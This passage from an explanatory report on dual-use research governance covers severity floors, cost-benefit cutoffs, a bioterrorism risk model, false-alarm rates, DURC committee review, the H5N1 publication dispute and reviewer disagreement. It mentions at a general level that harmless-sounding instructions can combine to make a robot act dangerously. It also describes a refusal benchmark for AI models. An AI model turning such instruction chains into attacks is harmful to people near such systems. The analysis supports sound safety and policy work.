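Floors work badly on dimensions that matter only in combination with others. A missing defence, for example, is dangerous only when somebody has an attack to use. The theoretical finding that Failure-First published openly despite its D-Score of 6 is that robots and other AI systems acting in the physical world cannot have full capability, certifiable safety and operational transparency all at once. A floor at 3 on either target scope or lack of defences would restrict it, although its zeros for specificity and reproducibility mean that it gives an attacker nothing to use. It rates high on lack of defences because its conclusion is that no complete defence is possible, which people who build or regulate robots have good reason to want to know.

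Failure-First also found that instructions that each sound harmless can combine to make a robot do something dangerous. This finding scores 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the total of 10 falls in the band where the D-Score rules out publication in any form. Failure-First published the general finding anyway but kept its worked scenarios private. Releasing them would have raised specificity from 1 to 3 and the total to 12.

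A floor with two conditions would handle both cases better. If it applied when lack of defences is 3 and specificity is at least 2, Failure-First could publish the impossibility result and the general finding about harmless instructions, but would have to restrict the scenarios. The journal could apply its severity floor only when ease of misuse is at least 1. That would still restrict manuscript A, but would reduce the number of extra combinations restricted from 20 to 10. The floor would remain non-compensatory, because once both conditions held, no low rating for accessibility or lack of defences could cancel it.

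### A model of bioterrorism risk

How much difference such combinations can make is clearest in a numerical model by Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the AI policy organisation GovAI. The model covers one narrow danger, an individual or a group of up to five people who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six quantities:

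1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. the share who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as the screening of DNA orders and the risk of discovery by police;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Records of degrees and of natural epidemics give a fair idea of the first and last of these quantities, but estimates of how many people would try differ by orders of magnitude. Righetti used historical cases, comparisons with other rare crimes, surveys and interviews to fill the gaps.

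When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates able to make a virus, from about 1% to 10%, the model's estimate of average annual deaths stayed below 10,000. It stayed below 33,000 when only the share of graduates who would try rose to one in a million. Raising both pushed it above 100,000. The experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes, so that losing one matters more when the others are thin. A floor tied to laboratory skill alone would therefore trigger restrictions over a change that might do fairly little harm by itself.

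Righetti defines two capability thresholds for AI systems in terms of experiments. A system crosses the first if a randomised trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It crosses the second if graduates using it can spend two weeks writing an attack plan that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

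If an AI system crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the model's estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and its estimate of average annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Part of the increase comes from assuming that graduates would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI improved their chances. Six subject specialists and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting events, reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers closer together.

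### Solving for the cutoff

A cutoff should reflect what restriction prevents and what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that somebody misuses an item after release, *L* the loss if they do, *r* the share of that loss that restriction would prevent, and *B* the benefit that restriction would sacrifice. Restriction is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* ÷ (*L* × *r*).

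Suppose misuse of a paper would kill 100,000 people, restriction would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and open publication would save 10 lives through better medicine. The journal should restrict the paper if the probability of misuse exceeds 10 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 2,000. If attackers could learn most of the content elsewhere, so that restriction would prevent only 2% of the deaths, the cutoff rises to 1 in 200. If misuse would kill only 1,000 people and restriction would again prevent a fifth of the deaths, the cutoff is 1 in 20.

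A severity floor applies whatever the probability of misuse, so it has to make sense even for the least likely misuse and the most beneficial paper. Rearranging the formula shows that this requires *L* > *B* ÷ (*p* × *r*). Suppose the probability of misuse is never below 1 in 10,000, no paper would save more than 10 lives, and restriction again prevents a fifth of the loss. The floor should then begin at 500,000 deaths. If the probability can be as low as 1 in a million, it should begin at 50 million. Designers who find that figure far too high could add a second condition, such as a minimum rating for ease of misuse, to exclude the least likely cases.

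The same formula can estimate how much safeguards for AI are worth. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. Safeguards that prevented half of those deaths would be worthwhile if they sacrificed less than about $50 billion a year in benefits. The reviewers' median of 6,000 additional deaths would lower that limit to about $26 billion.

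In most reviews, nobody has numbers this specific. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) write in *Biosecurity Policy in the US* that assessing risks and benefits is probably the most complicated part of applying the US policy on DURC, and they find it curious that the process has received so little attention. The benefit can be as hard to estimate as the danger, since it may depend on a treatment that another laboratory will develop years later. Even rough numbers are useful, however, because reviewers can use them to identify which assumption the decision depends on. Two reviewers who disagree about a paper may find that they agree on how deadly the attack would be and differ only on whether restriction would stop it.

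### How false alarms add up

Suppose a rule has five floors, each of which wrongly restricts 5% of safe items. If the errors are independent, the chance that a safe item avoids all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the rule restricts about 23% of safe items. Reducing that to 5% would require each floor to wrongly restrict only about 1% of safe items.

Errors will not usually be independent. A rater alarmed by the word "smallpox" may give high ratings on several dimensions at once, so the false alarms overlap. The total false-alarm rate ranges from 5% with complete overlap to 25% with none. Designers can measure their own rule's rate by running it on items they already know to be safe.

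The problem is worse when dangerous items are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 items is dangerous, and a rule restricts 95% of the dangerous items and 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 items, it restricts 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 2% of the restricted items are dangerous, even though the rule classifies about 95% of all items correctly.

Dangerous papers may be even rarer among journal submissions. Rappert reports 28 flagged papers among 74,000 submissions to the Nature Publishing Group. If those were the only dangerous ones, a rule with the same error rates would have caught 27 of them but also restricted about 3,700 safe papers. For half of the restricted papers to be dangerous, there would have to be about a hundred times as many dangerous submissions.

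A rule can be worth having even if most of the items it restricts are safe. In the first example, the journal wrongly restricts about 53 safe items for each dangerous one it catches. The rule still does more good than harm if each catch prevents more than 53 times the benefit lost through an average false alarm. That may well be true of a short delay or a request to identify oneself, but a ban is much harder to defend. Applying the rule only to a group that already looks suspicious raises the share of correct restrictions. If 1 in 10 items in that group is dangerous, the same error rates mean that 68% of restricted items are dangerous.

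Tests can hide this effect if dangerous items make up a far larger share of them than of real requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents 542 prompts for checking whether AI models refuse too much or too little. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, which had to be approved by consensus in three rounds of checking. Of these, 249 concern information so dangerous that a model should refuse everyone. If a filter blocked 95% of those and mistakenly blocked 5% of the others, about 94% of the prompts it blocked would be dangerous. With the same error rates, that figure would fall to about 2% among real users if one in every thousand of their requests were dangerous. The test is still valuable because it measures both error rates, which designers can combine with an estimate of how common dangerous requests are.

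### Where cutoffs come from in practice

Risk managers normally decide how much risk they will accept before they assess a particular danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria, estimates likelihood and consequences, and then compares the estimates with the criteria. Fixing the criteria first makes it harder to move a cutoff to get the result somebody wants.

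AI companies often do not state what level of risk is acceptable. Their safety frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only partial credit because it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

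Righetti's model shows what such a link could look like by estimating the deaths that would follow from a test result. A designer could run it in reverse, choosing an acceptable number of deaths and working out which test results would imply more. The answer would be very uncertain, since the model's 90% range for annual deaths after an AI system crosses both thresholds is 1,200 to 305,000. But critics could see which assumptions produced the cutoff and replace them with their own.

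A proxy can also miss dangerous items wherever the designers set the cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of the computation used in the initial training of a language model, which early rules used to decide which AI systems to regulate. It also warns that a system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on tests of general ability. A cutoff for general ability low enough to include such a system would also include a great many harmless ones.

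For most scores, nobody has yet done the work needed to justify a cutoff. RAND acknowledges that its tool for rating AI-aided changes to viruses would need thresholds based on data or expert consensus. Data are scarce, for the same reasons that misuse scores are hard to test, so consensus is more realistic for now. But experts can agree on a number without agreeing on what it measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree whether a model had reached them. Righetti's laboratory threshold comes close to this standard because evaluators can count how many graduates succeed, while the threshold for attack plans depends more on who sits on the panel.

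Some specialists would set cutoffs without waiting for good estimates of risk. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security nonprofit, held a workshop in Paris for policymakers, biosecurity experts and AI developers. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants recommended "if–then" rules, which tie a safeguard to a specific, measurable sign of danger. They argued that such rules allow timely action even when fully calculating the risk is impractical.

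### The case for caution and the reply

The precautionary argument for low cutoffs is that a journal can publish a restricted paper later but cannot take back one that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting also gives reviewers time to learn more about the danger and defenders time to prepare.

Uncertainty strengthens the argument. Suppose reviewers think the probability of misuse is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle estimate is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and a rule based on expected harm should use the average. The figure of 14,000 deaths a year in Righetti's model is also a middle estimate. If the estimates follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values and which Righetti often assumes for the model's inputs, the average is about four times higher, or nearly 60,000. A reviewer who uses only the middle estimate will set the cutoff too high.

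But restriction can also cause deaths. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes how Chinese researchers' quick release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome, and the exchange of findings that followed, helped scientists develop vaccines and control outbreaks. Suppose that restricting the paper in the earlier example would delay a vaccine by a week, and that the vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a day. Restriction would then lead to 7,000 deaths instead of 10, and the cutoff for the probability of misuse would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 35%. Benefits can have a long tail too, so reviewers who count only the worst outcomes of publication ignore the uncertainty about its benefits.

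Defence against attacks also depends on open research, because laboratories can't help fix weaknesses they never hear about. Rappert recounts that after 2001, people in both national security agencies and scientific organisations argued that restricting the free exchange of information might make countries less secure overall. This objection is strongest when defenders are numerous and scattered, since a journal can't easily brief them all in private, and weaker when a handful of companies can fix the problem, as with the flaw in DNA screening.

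Righetti argues that the estimated risk "demands action, but not overreaction". Tens of thousands of deaths a year would be grave, but governments would have to weigh them against other threats to public health, including natural pandemics. Righetti favours targeted safeguards, such as filtering out dangerous answers and limiting access to approved users, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

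The formula supports this view, because a mild restriction needs much less evidence than a severe one. Suppose again that misuse would kill 100,000 people. Limiting access would prevent 15% of those deaths and sacrifice benefits equivalent to one life, so it is justified once the probability of misuse exceeds 1 in 15,000. A ban would prevent 30% of the deaths but sacrifice benefits equivalent to 50 lives. Compared with limiting access, it prevents another 15,000 deaths and sacrifices the equivalent of another 49 lives, so it is justified only above about 1 in 300. Precaution is therefore a good argument for a low cutoff for limiting access, but a much weaker one for a low cutoff for a ban, unless limiting access would barely work.

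### Either side of the line

Any cutoff treats some nearly identical items differently. The journal publishes a manuscript with a total of 7 and limits access to one with a total of 8, though another rater might have reversed the two scores. A researcher whose manuscript is restricted can reasonably find this unfair.

If designers set the cutoff well, mistakes close to it should do little net harm, because the harm prevented by restriction and the benefit lost are almost equal there. This defence of a cutoff works for a fine scale, such as a probability, but less well for a five-point severity scale, where one step may separate ten thousand deaths from a million.

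Rating errors also cause more mistaken restrictions when many items belong just below the floor. Suppose the floor starts at a severity score of 4, and a journal receives 100 manuscripts that deserve a 3 and 10 that deserve a 4. If raters score 10% of each group one level too high and 10% one level too low, the floor applies to 10 manuscripts that deserved a 3 and 9 that deserved a 4, so 10 of the 19 restrictions are mistakes. A second rating for every manuscript scored 3 or 4 would be an easy precaution. A sharp threshold also gives people an incentive to redesign items to score just below it.

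A very large jump from no restriction to the next level can make reviewers unwilling to restrict anything. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 US directive allowed the government either to leave the results of basic research open or to classify them, with "nothing in between". Classification was impractical for studies already done in ordinary laboratories, so editors who received papers on making viruses more dangerous almost always published them in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety measures and often printed an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

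Intermediate tiers reduce the jump between open and restricted access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers based on the tool's risk and on whether the user has a legitimate purpose and a verified identity. A scientist who needs a high-risk tool could still get it after passing more checks, and the provider could better oversee how people use it.

A floor can also have steps. The journal could require safeguards at a severity of 3 and limited access at 4. Manuscript A would still go only to vetted readers, while the milder manuscript scoring 3, 1, 1 and 0 would be published with safeguards. If a rater scored A's severity one level too low, the journal would still require safeguards instead of publishing the paper without any. But it would also have to require them for every other manuscript with a severity of 3, and most of those are probably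 safe.

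## How expert review works case by case, and how far reviewers disagree

A single rating can trigger a restriction floor, but a committee reviewing a whole case has to consider much more. The 2014 US rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) came with a detailed guide to such reviews. The government revised those rules in 2024, and in July 2026 it announced an end to federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, CIDRAP reported. The 2014 guide still gives a good picture of case-by-case review, and the best study of disagreement between reviewers used its questions.

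### The committee and its questions

Each university or laboratory covered by the 2014 rules needed an "institutional review entity" of at least five people. The institution could set up a new committee, use its existing biosafety committee or turn to an outside one, which could be a commercial company. Together, the members needed enough expertise to judge the institution's research, and knowledge of government policy and risk assessment. Anyone who worked on a project or had a direct financial interest in it could take part in its review only to answer questions.

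The project's lead scientist had to notify the committee as soon as the work involved one of the fifteen listed agents. Members then read the grant proposal, progress reports, the scientist's own assessment, any earlier dual-use reviews, and similar published research. If the project could also produce one of the seven listed effects, they considered three aspects of the danger.

| Aspect | What members consider | What raises concern |
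|---|---|---|
| Ways to misuse the results | What is new, who will see it, whether it applies to other organisms | New findings, or known facts combined in a way that exposes a weakness |
| Ease of misuse | Skill, cost, equipment, time and any further advances needed | Results that somebody could misuse directly, cheaply and soon |
| Consequences | Type and scale of harm, and available drugs, vaccines or other defences | Harm to large populations, public panic or a costly response |

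The National Institutes of Health expected committee members to judge what was technically feasible, but not to know much about national security. A committee might therefore know how hard an attack would be but have little idea whether anyone wanted to attempt it.

If members decided that the project was DURC, they then asked who would benefit, how soon, and whether the same people would bear the risk. They also asked whether the results would help people build defences more readily than weapons. The guide contains no formula for combining the answers. According to the National Institutes of Health, talk of "weighing" wrongly suggests that risks and benefits are quantities on a common scale. Members were supposed to reach a defensible judgement by arguing with colleagues from different backgrounds, who could point out their biases and unstated assumptions.

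### Conditions and deadlines

The committee could attach conditions to almost any part of a project, such as stronger physical security, extra training or the use of a weakened strain of the microbe. If the planned strain had no treatment, members could ask whether a treatable one would serve the same purpose. They could also specify a result that would require the team to stop and return for another review.

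Conditions on publication included a delay, a different venue, a review before submission and the removal of particular details. In very rare cases, the committee could decide that part of the research should not happen, but the National Institutes of Health encouraged it to consult the funding agency first.

An institution had 30 days after the review to report the outcome to the agency. For DURC, it had 90 days to submit a draft plan for reducing the risk, and the agency had another 60 days to finalize it, so a project could wait five months for an approved plan. The committee then had to review the plan at least once a year.

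### Where judgement has the advantage

Mousepox was not among the fifteen listed agents, so the 2014 rules would not have required a review of an experiment like the Australian one that defeated immunity in mice. The rules did allow institutions to review unlisted work voluntarily, but somebody had to notice the danger first. In such a review, a virologist on the committee could have asked whether the same change would make smallpox deadlier, and the guide includes a question about other organisms.

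Specialists can also work out which part of a project is dangerous. In 2013, researchers described a new form of botulinum toxin with no effective treatment. Rappert recounts that after they consulted several US agencies, the journal agreed to publish the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the researchers planned to withhold until an antitoxin existed. A severity floor could have required limited access to the paper, but someone would still have had to identify the sequence as the part to withhold and decide that it could be released once there was an antitoxin.

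### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers were on H5N1, a bird-flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed 59% of those with recorded infections. Each team had made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads in people. Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus and killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier's was an adapted H5N1 virus, and accounts differed on how deadly it was.

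The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether the journals should publish. In December 2011 the board advised them to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the work. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members said they had agreed unanimously that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits, and they called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

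At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30, questioned the scientists and heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once his team had made some scientific clarifications.

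The majority concluded that neither revised paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information and cooperate less against flu.

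The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared both transmissible and about as dangerous as natural H5N1. They doubted that knowing the mutations would help anyone soon, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The dispute was partly about values and partly about what the experiment had produced. Eighteen experts had read the same paper and questioned its author, and they still disagreed about whether the virus was lethal. A floor for viruses that are both lethal and transmissible would have applied only if the virus was lethal, so the board would have had to settle that disagreement first. A floor for transmissibility alone would have avoided the question, but it would also have restricted Kawaoka's paper, which no board member still wanted to restrict.

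The papers and the available evidence had both changed before the board reversed its decision, which makes the reversal weaker evidence of inconsistency. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, argued in a leaked letter that officials at the National Institutes of Health had designed the March meeting to produce a reversal. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter and was published by CIDRAP News, which belongs to the centre Osterholm directs. He complained that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also complained that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had heard.

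CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the official who replied, rejected these charges. Patterson wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and had not commented on it, that surveillance experts from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had attended, and that many members had found the briefing helpful. Patterson answered the conflict-of-interest charge by saying that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality. This reply is weaker, because members who relied on outside specialists for technical facts could still have received a slanted account.

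The board also had fewer options in March than in December. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had effectively ruled out the option of publishing a short version and giving the details only to vetted experts. Patterson's letter explained that discussions after the first recommendation had concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. Members who preferred limited access therefore had to choose between full publication and none, so some of the 12 who voted for publication may not have thought it ideal. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper about two weeks later.

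### Four student projects

The H5N1 case shows one board divided over one paper. Measuring how much reviewers disagree more generally requires many people to judge the same projects independently. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) did this in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students through iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living things. Each participant assessed up to four past projects, and 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students reviewed each project.

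| Project | Aim | Possible misuse | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Use insects to carry viruses that protect crops from bacteria | Spread harmful viruses in the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Unusual amino acids | Build proteins from parts that organisms do not normally use | Design new toxins or evade DNA screening | None |
| Immune escape | Help a fungus kill cockroaches | Make other pathogens deadlier | None |
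| Psilocybin | Make a psychedelic drug in bacteria for medical research | Steal the drug or produce it illegally | 1 of 8 |

Participants read four to eight pages about a project and answered questions about its possible harms and benefits, adapted from the 2014 guide. They then rated the overall risk from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high") and said which of eight measures the team should take, from extra training to stopping the project.

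On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their average rating was 2.32, against 2.93 for the students, but Greene and colleagues found no sign that experts agreed with one another more than students did. The study had so few experts that it could have missed a modest difference in agreement. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be DURC also ranged from 3% to 100%.

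Two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures on average. They agreed 81% of the time on stopping or modifying the project, which few experts recommended, and 53% of the time on the other six measures. The experts endorsed 30% of the measures overall, and two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree 58% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be only about 0.05. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that the experts agreed largely because they shared a tendency to recommend few measures.

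The experts gave the cockroach fungus project the lowest average risk rating, and all of them would have let it continue. Yet iGEM regards it as a near miss. The team had not addressed the danger that somebody could use its methods on other pathogens, and iGEM added new rules the following year. The case shows that experts can agree with one another and still differ from people who have studied the same project, though iGEM's view does not prove that the project was dangerous.

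Participants who were excited about a project, or expected great benefits from it, did not rate its risk lower, contrary to a common suspicion about reviewers. If reviewers are too lenient, enthusiasm for the science may not be the main reason.

All of these people filled in a form with a numerical scale, so their disagreement is evidence against scoring as well as against free judgement. If iGEM had adopted a floor requiring restrictions at an overall risk of 4, at least one expert's rating would have triggered it and at least one other's would not have on each of the two projects with the widest spread. Answering the questions may not help much either. Students rated each project before and after going through them, and their average ratings hardly changed.

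Better rating scales might do more to reduce disagreement. The form labelled risk only from "very low" to "very high", without defining the levels. Rating separate, clearly defined dimensions helped Li and colleagues' annotators to agree. Greene and colleagues also suspect that some participants counted illegal drug production as a dual-use danger and others did not, which could explain why students gave the psilocybin project an average of 3.50 and experts only 1.80. A sentence in the instructions would have made clear whether drug production counted.

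Real committees probably disagree less than these individuals did, as Greene and colleagues acknowledge. Committee members can pool their knowledge and question the scientists, while several participants complained that they had too little information. The four projects were also borderline cases. They were chosen because they raised concern in a pilot survey, and iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous microbes. Experts would presumably agree more about baker's yeast or smallpox. But cases with obvious answers hardly need a committee, so disagreement over borderline cases matters most.

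### What five reviewers can miss

Two of the eight experts would have stopped the insect project. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a random panel of five includes none of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. By the same reasoning, the chance is about 51% for the psilocybin project, which one of the eight would have stopped. So one institution could approve a project without hearing an objection that a panel at another institution would have to address.

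If each member voted independently, about 10% of five-person panels would have a majority for stopping the insect project. Two similar laboratories could therefore receive opposite decisions because of who sat on their committees, even though their work posed much the same risk to the public.

These percentages come from only eight experts, so the true share who would stop the insect project could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The chance that a panel of five includes no such expert would then range from 85% down to less than 1%. The study is good evidence that panels of this size can miss a serious objection, but it cannot show how often they do.

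Discussion can make the problem worse through group polarisation, the tendency of people who already agree to become more certain after talking to one another. Five reviewers who all lean towards approval are unlikely to refuse a project after discussing it. Greene and colleagues note that this fits informal reports from institutions whose committees approve nearly everything, though those committees may see few dangerous projects.

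A larger panel would help to capture disagreement. If a quarter of experts object to a project, a panel needs 11 members to have at least a 95% chance of including one of them, and if an eighth object, it needs 23. Few universities could assemble 23 suitable people for each project. Greene and colleagues recommend an easier remedy, in which members form their opinions privately and then share them in full before the discussion begins. This makes it harder for confident or senior colleagues to sway the rest, but it doesn't add views that nobody on the panel holds.

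Greene and colleagues would also have reviewers write down the specific harm they fear and how it might happen. Two reviewers who both rate a project 4 may fear different harms and want different safeguards, and a reader could not tell this from the score alone.

### How little reviewers flag

Funders, like journals, have rarely flagged research as dangerous. Rappert reports that by the end of 2006, the Wellcome Trust had picked out three proposals for extra security scrutiny and judged none of them a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014, it flagged two more applications and rejected both because the science was weak. Rappert found that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have ultimately concluded that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits.

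The United States was spending billions of dollars more on biodefence at the time, much of it on the kind of research most likely to cause concern, so a shortage of dangerous projects probably does not fully explain this.

Some scientists evidently saw dangers that never reached a formal review. In a 2007 survey of US life scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research, their collaborators or how they published because they feared that bioterrorists might use the work. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to respond, so the true share is probably lower. Even a much lower share would far exceed the proportion of manuscripts that journals flagged.

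Rappert also argues that the usual form of review favours approval. Reviewers tend to take the benefits of research for granted and demand evidence for the risks, which is scarce, partly because weapons programmes are secret. They also judge one paper or proposal at a time. Each result usually adds only a little to earlier ones, so researchers can nearly always argue that the worrying part was already known. In 2005, for instance, scientists published the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus after a long series of funded and published studies. A funder that had reviewed the whole programme at the start could have decided whether it wanted the final result.

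DURC seems much more common inside research institutions. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a survey of US institutions in which 123 of 350 respondents (35%) said their workplace conducted such research. The share was 52% in government institutions and 17% in commercial ones. Several respondents may share a workplace, and research that falls under the policy does not necessarily face restrictions. Still, the figures suggest that the low counts at general journals and funders partly reflect how much harmless biology they handle.

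### A dispute over accidents

Experts can also disagree when they put numbers on a risk. After the H5N1 papers, a debate began about gain-of-function research, which alters microbes in ways that may make them deadlier, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. One question was how often such research might accidentally start a pandemic. This should be easier to estimate than how often somebody would misuse the results, because laboratories keep records of accidental infections.

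Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used those records to estimate that each year of work in one high-security laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of creating a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier used the same data but allowed for the special precautions in the H5N1 experiments, and concluded that an accidental pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of the dispute, in which he points out that that interval is more than twice the age of the universe.

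Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic in 10,000 years of laboratory work, about three million times the rate in Fouchier's estimate of one accident in 33 billion years. The estimates differ partly because Lipsitch and Inglesby considered laboratories of a general type, while Fouchier considered one unusually careful programme. But Fouchier also had a personal stake in the answer, and his estimate makes almost no allowance for precautions failing in unforeseen ways.

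The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later produced a third estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research, for the United States as a whole. This range is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure than to Fouchier's, but its high end is fifty times its low end.

Suppose a funder refused any project with more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would put a typical laboratory's project well above that limit, while Fouchier's figures would put his own project well below it. A strict cutoff would make decisions consistent only if the funder also settled whose estimate to use and how much credit to give for precautions. Reviewers have no comparable set of records for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious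 a risk as accidents.

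## What studies comparing formulas with experts have found

In fields such as medicine and parole, researchers can test experts and formulas on the same cases and compare their predictions with what happened. Formulas have usually been at least as accurate as experts. Whether dual-use review should use formulas too depends on why they do well in those fields, and on whether those reasons still hold when nobody sees the outcomes.

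### From parole boards to 136 studies

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. A clinician can judge the case informally, or someone can apply a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to the facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would succeed at college or commit another crime. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that the formula was more accurate in almost every study, although it used only part of the information the clinicians had.

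*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest of these studies, from the 1920s, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work history, added up the scores, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. He was right about 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. One prison psychiatrist was right about 85% and 30% respectively, and another about 80% and 51%, and both could set difficult cases aside as uncertain. Burgess's method did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each measure, but neither psychiatrist did that well on both. His rule was an unweighted sum with a cutoff, like the D-Score.

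In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein count 63 studies (46%) in which formulas did better, 8 (6%) in which experts did better and 65 (48%) that showed no difference. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht reports that a 2006 review of 48 comparisons favoured formulas in 52%, experts in 10% and neither in 38%.

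In about half of the cases, a formula would at best have saved time. The largest gains came on tasks as varied as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. Suicide attempts are uncommon, so formulas can work for rare events if someone records them.

### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that a formula often beats human judges even when it gives every measure equal weight, as long as the measures are on a common scale. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

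| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

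The table may exaggerate how badly experts do. The judges in the second and third rows were students, and the admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 cases. But the judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and only five of them did better than a formula with equal weights.

Researchers built the imitations by estimating how much weight each judge had given to each fact and applying those weights mechanically to the cases. The imitation usually predicted outcomes better than the judge because it treated similar cases the same way. Suppose a reviewer's approach would correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes if the reviewer applied it perfectly, but the reviewer's scores from two readings of the same files correlate at only 0.64. Random inconsistency then reduces the reviewer's correlation with the outcomes to 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4.

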